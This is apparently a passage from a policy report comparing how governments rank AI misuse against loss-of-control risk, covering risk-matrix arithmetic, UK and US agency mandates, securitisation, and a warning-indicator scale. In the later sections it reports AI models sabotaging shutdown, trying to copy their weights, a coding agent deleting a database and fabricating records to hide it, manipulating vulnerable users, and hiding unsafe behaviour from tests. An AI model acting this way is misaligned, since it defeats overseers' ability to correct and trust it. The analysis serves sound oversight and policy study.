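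*(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.67*

which gives about 3.9%. Most people who worry about loss of control, however, expect the risk to grow. Suppose the rate starts at zero and rises steadily, so that after *t* years it equals *ct*. The chance that control has failed by then is

*1 − exp(−ct²/2)*

This reaches 33% after ten years if *c* is about 0.008, which makes the first-year probability only 0.4%. The table shows both versions with the score each would get on the British likelihood scale.

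| Window | Constant rate | Score | Rate rising from zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9% | 3 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 2 years | 7.7% | 4 | 1.6% | 3 |
| 5 years | 18% | 4 | 9.5% | 4 |
| 10 years | 33% | 5 | 33% | 5 |

Two analysts who agree on the probability of a risk over the next decade could differ tenfold on its probability next year. On the British five-year window, both estimates score 4, the same as a pandemic. On a one-year window, the estimate that rises over time scores 2.

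The time window also changes how loss of control compares with misuse. If a serious misuse event had a steady 5% chance each year, it would be about 12 times as likely next year as loss of control at the rising rate. Over ten years, the probabilities would be 40% for misuse and 33% for loss of control.

An annual list with a fixed cut-off can leave out a rising risk for years. With a cut-off of 5% a year, loss of control at the rising rate would first qualify in the seventh year. By then, the chance that it had already happened would be about 13%.

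Other slow dangers also rank lower over short time horizons. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which ranks risks largely by surveying experts, environmental risks have slipped down the two-year list. They still make up half of the top ten on the ten-year list, where extreme weather ranks first.

These scores are probably too high for loss of control, because the 33% covers any case of AI operating outside human control, including mild ones. A British official would need the likelihood of a specific reasonable worst-case scenario. If only one case in ten became that bad, the five-year probability would fall to about 2% at the constant rate, which scores 3, and about 1% at the rising rate, which is on the border between 2 and 3. There is also no evidence that the rate rises in a straight line, and better safeguards could make it fall.

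### What a matrix hides

In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox found that when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to poorer decisions than chance would.

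Misuse and loss of control are close to that situation. Suppose a misuse attack that kills 10,000 people has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a loss of control that kills 10 million has a constant 0.4% chance each year. Over two years, the attack has a just under 10% chance of happening and scores 4 for likelihood. Over five years, the loss of control has a 2% chance and scores 3. On deaths alone, both get the maximum impact score of 5, so the attack ranks higher. But the attack would cause an average of 500 deaths a year, and the loss of control would cause 40,000, or 80 times as many.

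The cause is the cap on the impact scale. Below the cap, the British matrix suits this purpose well, because each step up in likelihood or deaths is a roughly fivefold increase, so risks with similar expected death tolls lie along the same diagonal. If the scale for deaths continued in the same way, 10,000 deaths would score 6 and 10 million would score 10, and the loss of control would clearly outrank the attack.

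The cap suits emergency planners, who use the register to decide what responders need, because an event with several thousand deaths would already overwhelm most hospitals and mortuaries. The register also mainly counts harm within the UK. But the cap misleads a minister who reads the matrix as a guide to which catastrophe to prevent.

The reasonable worst-case scenario has a similar effect. Officials are supposed to discount highly unlikely variations. For loss of control, this would exclude the strict, irreversible degree, which worries many AI researchers most, and leave something like a prolonged attack on infrastructure. That scenario is sensible for planning and probably the best one to enter in the register.

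The US National Research Council has twice warned against relying too heavily on official risk rankings. In 2008 it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked dangerous pathogens, and advised the government not to base decisions on it until the department had fixed the assessment's flaws. One central flaw was that the model treated terrorists' choices as fixed probabilities, although terrorists adapt to defences. In 2010 the council found the department's analysis of natural disasters sound, but most of its other risk analysis too weak to support decisions. It also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk.

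These reviews give less reason to trust a numerical ranking that puts misuse first. There is more evidence for misuse risk than for loss-of-control risk, but the council considered estimates of the probability that someone will attempt a mass-casualty attack among the least reliable.

### Assessments that look further ahead

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a report on British risk planning after the COVID-19 pandemic. The committee criticised the government's approach as centralised and opaque. It considered the two-year horizon then in use too short and found that officials paid too little attention to slow-developing risks and to unlikely but very severe events.

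The government has since changed much of this. It lengthened the window for non-malicious risks to five years, and its departments now assess several scenarios for some risks instead of one. Expert panels with independent chairs review the results, according to the Cabinet Office. Officials also created the chronic risks process and published its findings, which were at first classified. But malicious risks still have a two-year window, all death tolls above 1,000 still get the same score, and the chronic risks process has so far not publicly covered loss of control.

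The US Congress took a much longer view in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which called for expert estimates covering the next 30 years. RAND carried out the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) for the Department of Homeland Security. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

RAND's researchers treated AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse, for instance by helping people create a pathogen or destabilising a nuclear crisis. They also discussed failures of critical systems and the possibility that humans lose the power to direct their own future. They expected the risk to grow over the coming decade but found deep uncertainty and disagreement about its size. By comparison, scientists can estimate the odds of a large asteroid impact quite well from craters and telescope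 surveys.

The assessment shows that a US government department can commission work on loss of control without an adversary or a one-year deadline. It doesn't settle how the two risks rank, because a risk that mainly amplifies others can't be ranked in a single place. For example, much of the pandemic risk that AI adds would be counted in the estimate for pandemics.

In a later RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They thought nuclear war very unlikely to kill everyone but could not rule out extinction by the other two routes. An AI system would have to pursue extinction as a goal, gain influence over key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running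 without human maintenance. Any route would take great effort and probably a long time, which would give people a chance to respond.

The study supports the practitioners who put the chance of extinction below 1%, though it gives no probability of its own. It is weaker evidence about bounded loss of control, because a system could do enormous damage without meeting all four conditions.

### When misuse should come first

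A government should spend its next pound where it prevents the most harm, which depends on how much the spending reduces each risk. That may not be loss of control, even if loss of control has the higher expected toll. The illustrative inputs below use the 5% yearly risk of an attack that kills 10,000 people and the 0.4% first-year risk of loss of control, with a toll of 10 million.

| | Misuse | Loss of control, 1% reduction | Loss of control, 0.1% reduction |
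|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 500 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Risk removed by the same effort | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected lives saved a year | 100 | 400 | 40 |

Misuse ranks first whenever the same effort would reduce the risk of loss of control by less than 0.25%. Such a small reduction is plausible because no one has shown how to keep a much more capable AI system under control, so money spent on the problem may achieve nothing. By contrast, governments know how to infiltrate a terrorist group, restrict dangerous materials and patch a hospital's computers, and they can often see within months whether these measures work.

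The calculation also favours loss of control because it is based on the assumption that every such event kills 10 million people. If only one in ten does, the expected toll drops to 4,000 deaths a year. A 1% reduction then saves 40 lives, and the effort would have to remove at least 2.5% of the risk to match the misuse programme. Officials have another good reason for caution, because multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by a huge toll can justify almost any spending. An agency that set its priorities this way would also have to change them whenever someone revised a rough estimate.

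The argument is weaker over a longer period. If the rate is rising, most of the danger lies in later years, while research on control takes years to produce results. Suppose work begun now cut the ten-year risk by 0.1%. If that risk were a 33% chance of 10 million deaths, the work would save an expected 3,300 lives, compared with 1,000 from ten years of the misuse programme. If only one event in ten were that deadly, it would save an expected 330, and misuse would again rank first. The ranking depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well, the share of failures that become catastrophic and the amount by which funding can reduce the risk.

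Direct evidence on the second number is scarce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also includes expert estimates of risk that assume governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. The experts expected these precautions to make harm less severe, but they still put the five-year chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and for dangerous capabilities in AI systems. This gives little support to the idea that misuse is the easy problem and loss of control the hopeless one. But the experts didn't estimate what a given budget would achieve, which the calculation needs.

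A ranking can also hide how the benefit of extra spending falls as a budget grows. Agencies already spend heavily against terrorists and hackers, so they have probably taken the cheapest measures, but hardly anyone in government works on loss of control. A small team working on it might achieve more than the same team added to a large counter-terrorism programme, even if misuse deserves most of the total budget.

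Some defences work against both loss of control and misuse. The UK government plans for consequences whatever their cause, so its pandemic exercises and disease surveillance would help against an engineered virus whether a terrorist or an AI system had released it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each AI system only the permissions its task requires, which limits what an agent can do if it is misaligned or if a criminal hijacks it. Other measures are more specialised. For example, training a model to refuse questions about nerve gas does little to stop it from evading its operators.

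With the same illustrative figures, a shared defence that cut misuse by only 5% and loss of control by 0.2% would save 105 lives a year, 25 from misuse and 80 from loss of control. The programme that targets misuse alone would save 100. If only one loss of control in ten is catastrophic, the shared defence would save 33 lives a year and would be worthwhile only if it cost less than a third as much as the misuse programme.

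## How agency mandates and interests divide the two risks

A danger gets staff and money only when some agency is responsible for it, and the choice of agency affects what the government does. Misuse of AI mostly went to agencies that already pursued hackers, terrorists and spies, but no agency was already responsible for loss of control at a domestic AI company. Since early 2025, Britain has kept technical teams working on loss of control under a new name, while the United States has renamed its nearest equivalent twice and still has no agency with loss of control as a main duty.

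### How governments assign a risk

Governments seldom create an agency for a new danger. Officials usually choose an existing body whose legal duties come close to covering it, and a law, directive or ministerial decision confirms the choice. The agency can then request money, hire specialists, apply its legal powers and build ties with companies and foreign services. Its staff then argue for the subject in the next budget round, so an early assignment tends to last.

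Misuse was easy to assign because AI mostly gives people new tools for old crimes. The American arrangements look roughly like this.

| Form of misuse | Agencies that already handle it | Legal powers | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | FBI, cybersecurity agency, National Security Agency (NSA) | Computer crime law | Security companies, infrastructure operators |
| Terrorist use of AI | FBI, National Counterterrorism Center | Surveillance warrants, laws against supporting terrorists | Local police, allied services |
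| Chemical and biological weapons | FBI, health and agriculture departments | Weapons laws, permits for dangerous pathogens | Laboratories, suppliers of synthetic DNA |
| Theft of models by foreign states | FBI counter-intelligence, Commerce Department | Economic espionage law, export controls | AI companies, chipmakers |

Suppose a company in San Francisco discovers that an unreleased model has copied itself to outside servers, and its engineers can't find all the copies. The CIA and the NSA collect foreign intelligence, but this case involves no foreign actor. The FBI could investigate the intrusion into the servers but would be looking for a person to charge. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misled its customers, usually long after the event. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises hospitals and power companies but can't order an AI developer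 to do much. The Federal Emergency Management Agency helps states cope with disasters, but none has happened yet. All of these agencies could help, but none has a duty to find out about such a model before it does damage.

Confusion over who handles AI safety concerns reaches the top of government. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), when Amazon had concerns about safety issues at Anthropic in 2026, its point of contact was the Treasury Secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

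California has gone further than the federal government. A 2025 state law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some kinds of loss of control, to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which has little expertise in AI.

### Britain: from "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study. All are forms of misuse, and each had an existing government partner. The Home Office joined a new criminal misuse team, the defence ministry's science laboratory would help assess the risks of advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre offered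 its expertise.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle turned to future dangers only in the last substantive paragraph, writing that they might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore them.

Critics expected the institute's work to narrow. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw a pivot from safety to national security, as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treated the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Security Institute, replied in effect that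 nothing fundamental had changed because it had focused on security from the start.

Events have mostly supported Hogarth on loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing, written for a debate in January 2026, describes two teams that remained after the renaming. The control team designs and tests procedures to keep AI systems from undermining their operators, such as having people audit actions that an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious. The alignment team funds research into making systems follow human intentions. The technology department also has a Central AI Risk Function, which works with the institute on AI risks, including loss of control. The government also commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for a loss-of-control emergency. RAND's advice in July 2025 included a shared definition, detection criteria and clear escalation procedures.

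The institute has continued the control work under its new name, through its 2026 tests for sabotage and its warnings about monitoring. But its legal position is weak. In January 2025 the government said it would make the institute a statutory body, one established by Parliament in law. A year later the government had published no AI safety bill, and Britain had no AI-specific legislation.

### The United States: from "Safety" to "Standards and Innovation"

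The American institute leaned towards misuse even before its name changed. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Dual-use models have ordinary uses but could also help people do serious harm. The draft advises developers to predict how someone might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the danger before release and watch for misuse afterwards. It covers only deliberate misuse, not a model that acts against its own operators. The institute does not appear to have published a final version.

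In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he made it the main government contact for AI companies and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not mention loss of control. The nearest item is a search for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. The stated priorities for American systems concern misuse.

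The centre has become much weaker since 2025. At that time, FedScoop, which covers government technology, thought its primary role was largely unchanged, and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described a continuing core mission. Those were fair readings then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre also has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

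Security agencies have taken over part of the job of reviewing advanced AI models. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the NSA decide which systems are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers may then voluntarily submit for government review. Developers share a model up to 30 days before giving it to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. These measures mostly serve cyber defence, but a reviewer with up to 30 days' access could also test whether a model resists control. It is unclear whether anyone does so. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing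 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, at the head of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group coordinates the government's dealings with the public and with AI companies, and reports to the President and the White House chief of staff. This role could in principle let the country's senior intelligence official take charge of loss-of-control risk, but Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group had no statutory authority or budget.

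### What Congress and the Pentagon have done

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would settle which agency is responsible. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of classified work. Developers that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

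The bill names loss of control alongside misuse by foreign adversaries and terrorists. Its definition of loss of control is very broad, covering a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, pursues goals its designers did not intend, changes its own safety constraints without permission, or undermines attempts to shut it down. Some of these describe misalignment or minor deviation, and even the coding system that wiped a company's database would qualify. A broad definition makes sense for collecting early evidence but would be a poor basis for declaring an emergency.

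The bill has not become law and will lapse if the present Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that an industry coalition is already appealing to the next Congress, in which Democrats take over the majority.

Congress passed a smaller measure in the annual defence act that became law in December 2025. It required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across most tasks), and develop policies for adopting and governing them and reducing their risks. It must also study what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by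 the end of January 2027. Its work could include loss of control, but only within the defence department, so it would not cover a commercial model that the department doesn't use.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, prioritizes speed. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. With unusual frankness, Hegseth also asks the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment".

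The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, extends a similar approach to all national security agencies. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to adoption first. The new memorandum still requires the AI systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it requires agencies to prioritize research on these properties. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the opposite of loss of control.

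Three details show how far this concern extends.

- **Whose systems.** The requirement applies to AI that the national security agencies use. For everyone else's AI, the memorandum tells the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign technology. It contains no similar task for American models outside government.
- **What counts as an incident.** The definition of incident response covers degraded performance and lost data, whether or not anyone intended them. A system that performed extremely well in pursuit of the wrong goal might not fit.
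- **Who can switch it off.** Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product in a crisis. It also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous fault would have to wait for officials to agree before acting.

The memorandum remains in force. Most of its deadlines for new policies, testing methods and a classified annex fell in September and early October. Because the annex is secret, the public can't tell whether it covers loss of control in more depth.

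### Method, evidence or interest?

Three explanations could account for the priority that these bodies give to misuse. They are compatible, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Why misuse comes first | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Definitions, time windows and risk lists favour dangers with an adversary | The same government treats loss of control differently when it uses another method |
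| Evidence | Misuse has many documented cases and severe loss of control has none | Bodies with no stake also put misuse first, and priorities change as incidents accumulate |
| Interest | Agencies want to buy AI quickly, stay ahead of China and keep the companies' help | Buyers and promoters of AI give loss of control less weight than other bodies do |

Institutions can act on their interests in good faith. An army that expects to face Chinese AI in battle has good reason to want its own soon, and a government that can't test models without the companies' expertise has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

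Britain provides the clearest evidence that the method of compiling a risk register affects what it includes. Its technology department's AI risk register includes loss of control, but the national risk register does not. The same government produces both, with the same evidence and commercial interests, so the difference must come mostly from how officials compile each one.

Comparing the British and American institutes is a similar test of the role of interests. They had much the same technical methods and evidence, and NIST, the American institute's parent agency, records that the two tested a model together before its release. After 2025, the British institute kept its teams for control and alignment, while the American institute's published priorities were misuse and foreign models. Political priorities, particularly the Trump administration's wish to help American companies and outcompete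 China, explain this difference better than methods or evidence do. The comparison isn't perfect, because the British institute has eight times the money and can afford to study more subjects.

An agency doesn't have to buy AI for national security to put misuse ahead of loss of control. The British institute's ministers put misuse first when they described its work, and the Cabinet Office left loss of control out of the national register although it has no obvious stake in buying advanced models. The American centre under the Commerce Department was not a military buyer either, and its draft guidance concentrated on misuse under a president who favoured AI safety rules. The European Commission, acting as a regulator, does give loss of control the same standing as weapons and cyberattacks, as we would expect if buying AI were the main reason agencies put misuse first.

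The Commerce Department has a different interest, since its job is to promote American business. Any remedy for loss of control falls mainly on the developer, who may have to delay a model or restrict what it can do. With misuse, a government can divide the burden between the developer and the police, and blame the criminal. An agency that depends on companies' goodwill might therefore find misuse the easier subject, though no official has said so.

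Rivalry with China explains the attention to foreign models better than it explains the silence about loss of control. Chinese officials face the same rivalry, yet a Chinese standards committee has made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Rivalry doesn't prevent a government from discussing the danger, although it may affect how much the government will slow down to avoid it.

Evidence has also moved policy. Klare attributes Washington's greater caution in June 2026 partly to models that had got around their developers' restrictions. Klare also points to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and to a dispute in which Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But the administration's main response was a clearinghouse for software flaws and a review in which the NSA has the leading role. Although some of the evidence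 concerned models misbehaving, the response went largely to the agencies that handle hackers. Existing mandates can shape the response to new evidence in this way, because agencies propose what they already know how to do.

The 2026 survey of security practitioners also supports the interest explanation, though only weakly because of how the researchers recruited respondents. According to the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents preferred a balance tilted towards caution and agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. Many had served in the defence department. If the evidence alone justified the Pentagon's acceptance of imperfect alignment, one would expect these respondents to be less cautious.

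Method and evidence together explain why so many places, including those with nothing to sell or buy, put misuse ahead of loss of control. Interest explains more of what the United States has done since 2025, above all its emphasis on fast adoption and its neglect of its own testing centre. If funding for loss-of-control testing remains tiny in the next American budget, after a year of serious incidents, lack of evidence will be a much less convincing excuse.

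### What changes when an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists have long warned of side effects from putting a security agency in charge of an issue, as reformers who want more attention to loss of control might propose. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out securitisation theory, which concerns how an issue comes to count as a security matter.

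In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory of securitisation, a leader or official presents something as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state or the nation, and argues that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. If the audience accepts this, the issue is securitised. Fewer people then make the decisions, and they decide faster and with less scrutiny. The theory applies whether the danger is real or imaginary. The three scholars generally thought it better to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and courts can intervene.

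By this standard, Britain's renaming was a mild case. Kyle claimed no emergency powers, but the change gave the Home Office and the defence laboratory more say and left out people who studied bias. Lutnick went in the opposite direction in 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But within 16 months, the NSA was deciding which models deserved review and the intelligence director was leading the AI task force.

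One of critics' two main worries about putting a security agency in charge of loss-of-control risk is that it could speed up a race between America and China. Security officials compare their country with its rivals, so an official who fears that a careless Chinese laboratory will lose control of a powerful system may conclude that America must build one first. Chinese officials can reason the same way, which would leave both sides less time to make their systems safe. The June 2026 memorandum already sets the goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", which would make it awkward for the agency to recommend a delay if one were needed.

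Secrecy is the other worry, and it may do more harm here than with ordinary weapons. If one company's model evades its monitors, competitors probably need to know, because their models may have the same fault. Classification would keep the details from them and from outside researchers who might find a solution. Voters would also find it harder to judge whether the government was underreacting or exaggerating.

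Defenders can reply that companies were racing long before security agencies took an interest, and that companies also keep most of their internal evidence secret. Security agencies have resources that a small civilian institute lacks, such as secure facilities, round-the-clock staff and experience protecting valuable technology from theft. Some details ought to stay secret, since a full account of how a model escaped could help a criminal make another escape. Governments also use intelligence to check whether rivals are keeping their promises, and an agreement to limit dangerous AI development would need such checks. The danger may favour cooperation, because a government gains nothing if a rival's system escapes and spreads across the world's networks.

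The critics probably have the better argument about the race as long as the agency in charge also has orders to adopt AI quickly. A separate body with no duty to win would face less of a conflict. The record supports them less on secrecy. Britain's institute has "Security" in its name and close ties to the defence ministry, yet it publishes studies of sabotage and evasion. The American centre has stopped publishing, although it is part of a civilian department. ABC News reports that some people hope the centre's new closeness to the White House will bring it more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings. A legal duty to publish test results, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, would probably do more for openness than keeping the subject away from security agencies.

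## Warning indicators and the 2026 agent break-ins

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to notice when a danger is getting closer. Analysts decide in advance what they would expect to see before an attack, then watch for it. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology adapted the method to loss of control, and the break-ins that summer were the first serious test of the adapted version.

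### How indications and warning works

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, US agencies developed the method after the Second World War to anticipate events such as missile launches and troop build-ups. The classic account is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise*. Grabo worked from 1950 to 1975 for the Watch Committee, the US body that looked for signs of an impending attack. She wrote the book as a classified handbook in the 1970s, and an abridged version came out in 2002.

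Analysts start from a scenario, such as a Soviet invasion of West Germany, and list the things an army would have to do first, such as cancelling leave, moving fuel forward and opening field hospitals. These are called indicators. Collectors look for them with satellites, listening posts and informants, and a confirmed sighting is called an indication. Officials choose a threshold in advance, perhaps several unusual activities in the same week, and agree on what they will do if the indications reach it, such as recalling troops or dispersing aircraft.

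Grabo took indicators from general military logic, from what analysts knew of a particular army's doctrine, and from how that army had behaved in recent crises. She also cautioned that ticking off a list isn't enough to produce a warning. An analyst has to judge what the other side intends to do, and the warning doesn't exist until it reaches the people who can act on it.

The US military defines both indicators and indications in terms of an opponent. An indicator is information that reflects "the intention or capability of an adversary", and an indication is information that bears on the intention of a potential enemy. These definitions work for watching an army, because its preparations usually reveal a decision by its leaders. But people can lose control of an AI system without anyone deciding that they should, so an analyst who applied the definitions strictly would have nothing to watch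 for.

### The seven indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues removed the adversary from the definitions of "indicator" and "indication". In their usage, an indicator is something an AI system might do that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of such behaviour, whether in a laboratory or in ordinary use. They drew up the list after four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, plus interviews and two crisis exercises.

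| Indicator | Meaning | Example from their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing aligned | In tests, models that expected replacement sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting susceptible people or weak oversight | Models that learned from user feedback targeted vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total |
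| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | The coding agent that wiped a company's database made up more than 4,000 user records to hide it |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or other resources beyond set limits | None listed under this heading |
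| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | The game-playing agent ignored a coin that researchers had moved |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

The evidence is uneven. The shutdown result comes from early trials by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not stop it in every model. The evidence for drift is weaker. It comes from a 2023 study that compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models, so it shows the effects of OpenAI's updates rather than how a model decays in use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code from AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation. Researchers found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, but careless human programmers also write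 insecure code.

The paper describes 11 kinds of documented behaviour but lists none under unauthorised resource acquisition, although the attempts to copy weights come close. The omission mattered a few months later, because that was the indicator common to all of the summer's break-ins.

### Why most alarms would be false

An indicator is useful if it appears often in dangerous systems and seldom in safe ones. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are heading for loss of control, and that an indicator appears in 90% of those and in 30% of the rest. Of 1,000 systems, 10 are dangerous and 9 of them show the sign. So do 297 of the 990 safe ones. The chance that a system showing the sign is dangerous is therefore

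*9 / (9 + 297) ≈ 2.9%*

The sign roughly triples the probability, from 1% to 3%, but about 97% of the alarms are false. Nobody knows the real rates, so these are invented, but changing them shows what matters most.

| Sign appears in dangerous systems | Sign appears in safe systems | Chance of danger after seeing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 45% | 30% | 1.5% |
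| 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.3% |

The best way to improve a warning indicator is to define it so that fewer safe systems show it. A behaviour that many ordinary models show in tests, such as giving a confident false answer, is therefore a poor indicator, however alarming it looks.

If all seven indicators were independent and each were as good as the one above, five of them together would raise the probability from 1% to 71%, and all seven would raise it to 96%. The real gain from combining them is far smaller because scheming, deception and manipulation overlap so much that one incident can easily count as all three.

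Whether 3% is enough to act on depends on the action. Auditing 306 systems to find nine dangerous ones would probably be worth the money. Switching off all 306 would also shut down 297 safe ones, and officials who did that a few times would stop trusting the warnings.

Cold War analysts had some protection against false alarms because they could watch Soviet exercises and learn what a build-up without an attack looked like. They could also study real invasions. No loss-of-control catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check whether the seven indicators would precede one, or whether the list omits the most important sign.

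AI systems may also learn to hide warning signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training sometimes taught models to recognise tests and hide unsafe behaviour better. A developer who trains a model until an indicator disappears may therefore have removed the danger or only the evidence of it. The lower rows of the table show what happens when dangerous systems hide a sign. If they show it only as often as safe systems do, an analyst learns nothing from it. If they show it less often, a system that shows the sign is less likely to be dangerous than one that doesn't.

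Armies hide their preparations too, but they need fuel to invade. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is acquiring resources without authorisation, because a system acting outside its limits needs accounts, network connections or computing power that someone can monitor. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest watching for unexpected connections and unusual requests for permission. These signs are harder to conceal than a model's goals and take much less effort to look for.

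### The warning levels

The paper combines the indicators into a scale from 0 to 5, partly inspired by Britain's terrorism threat levels. "Production" here means ordinary use rather than research or testing.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 (low) | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
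| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across several production incidents, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures don't work and harm is happening at scale |

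Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on which level applied in February 2026. Their evidence would have supported at least Level 2, since the deleted database was a production incident. The incident also met much of Level 4, because they found deception, self-preservation and scheming, the agent concealed what it had done, and the company lost data at least temporarily. The criteria are unclear about how many of these conditions must hold at once. The wording needs work, since few people would want a severe national alert over a database that engineers recovered.

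The paper also leaves the method's last step, response, for later publications. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers this a general weakness of the literature, which he argues deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Governments could do little after an incident of the second kind, so they would have to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI system could attack.

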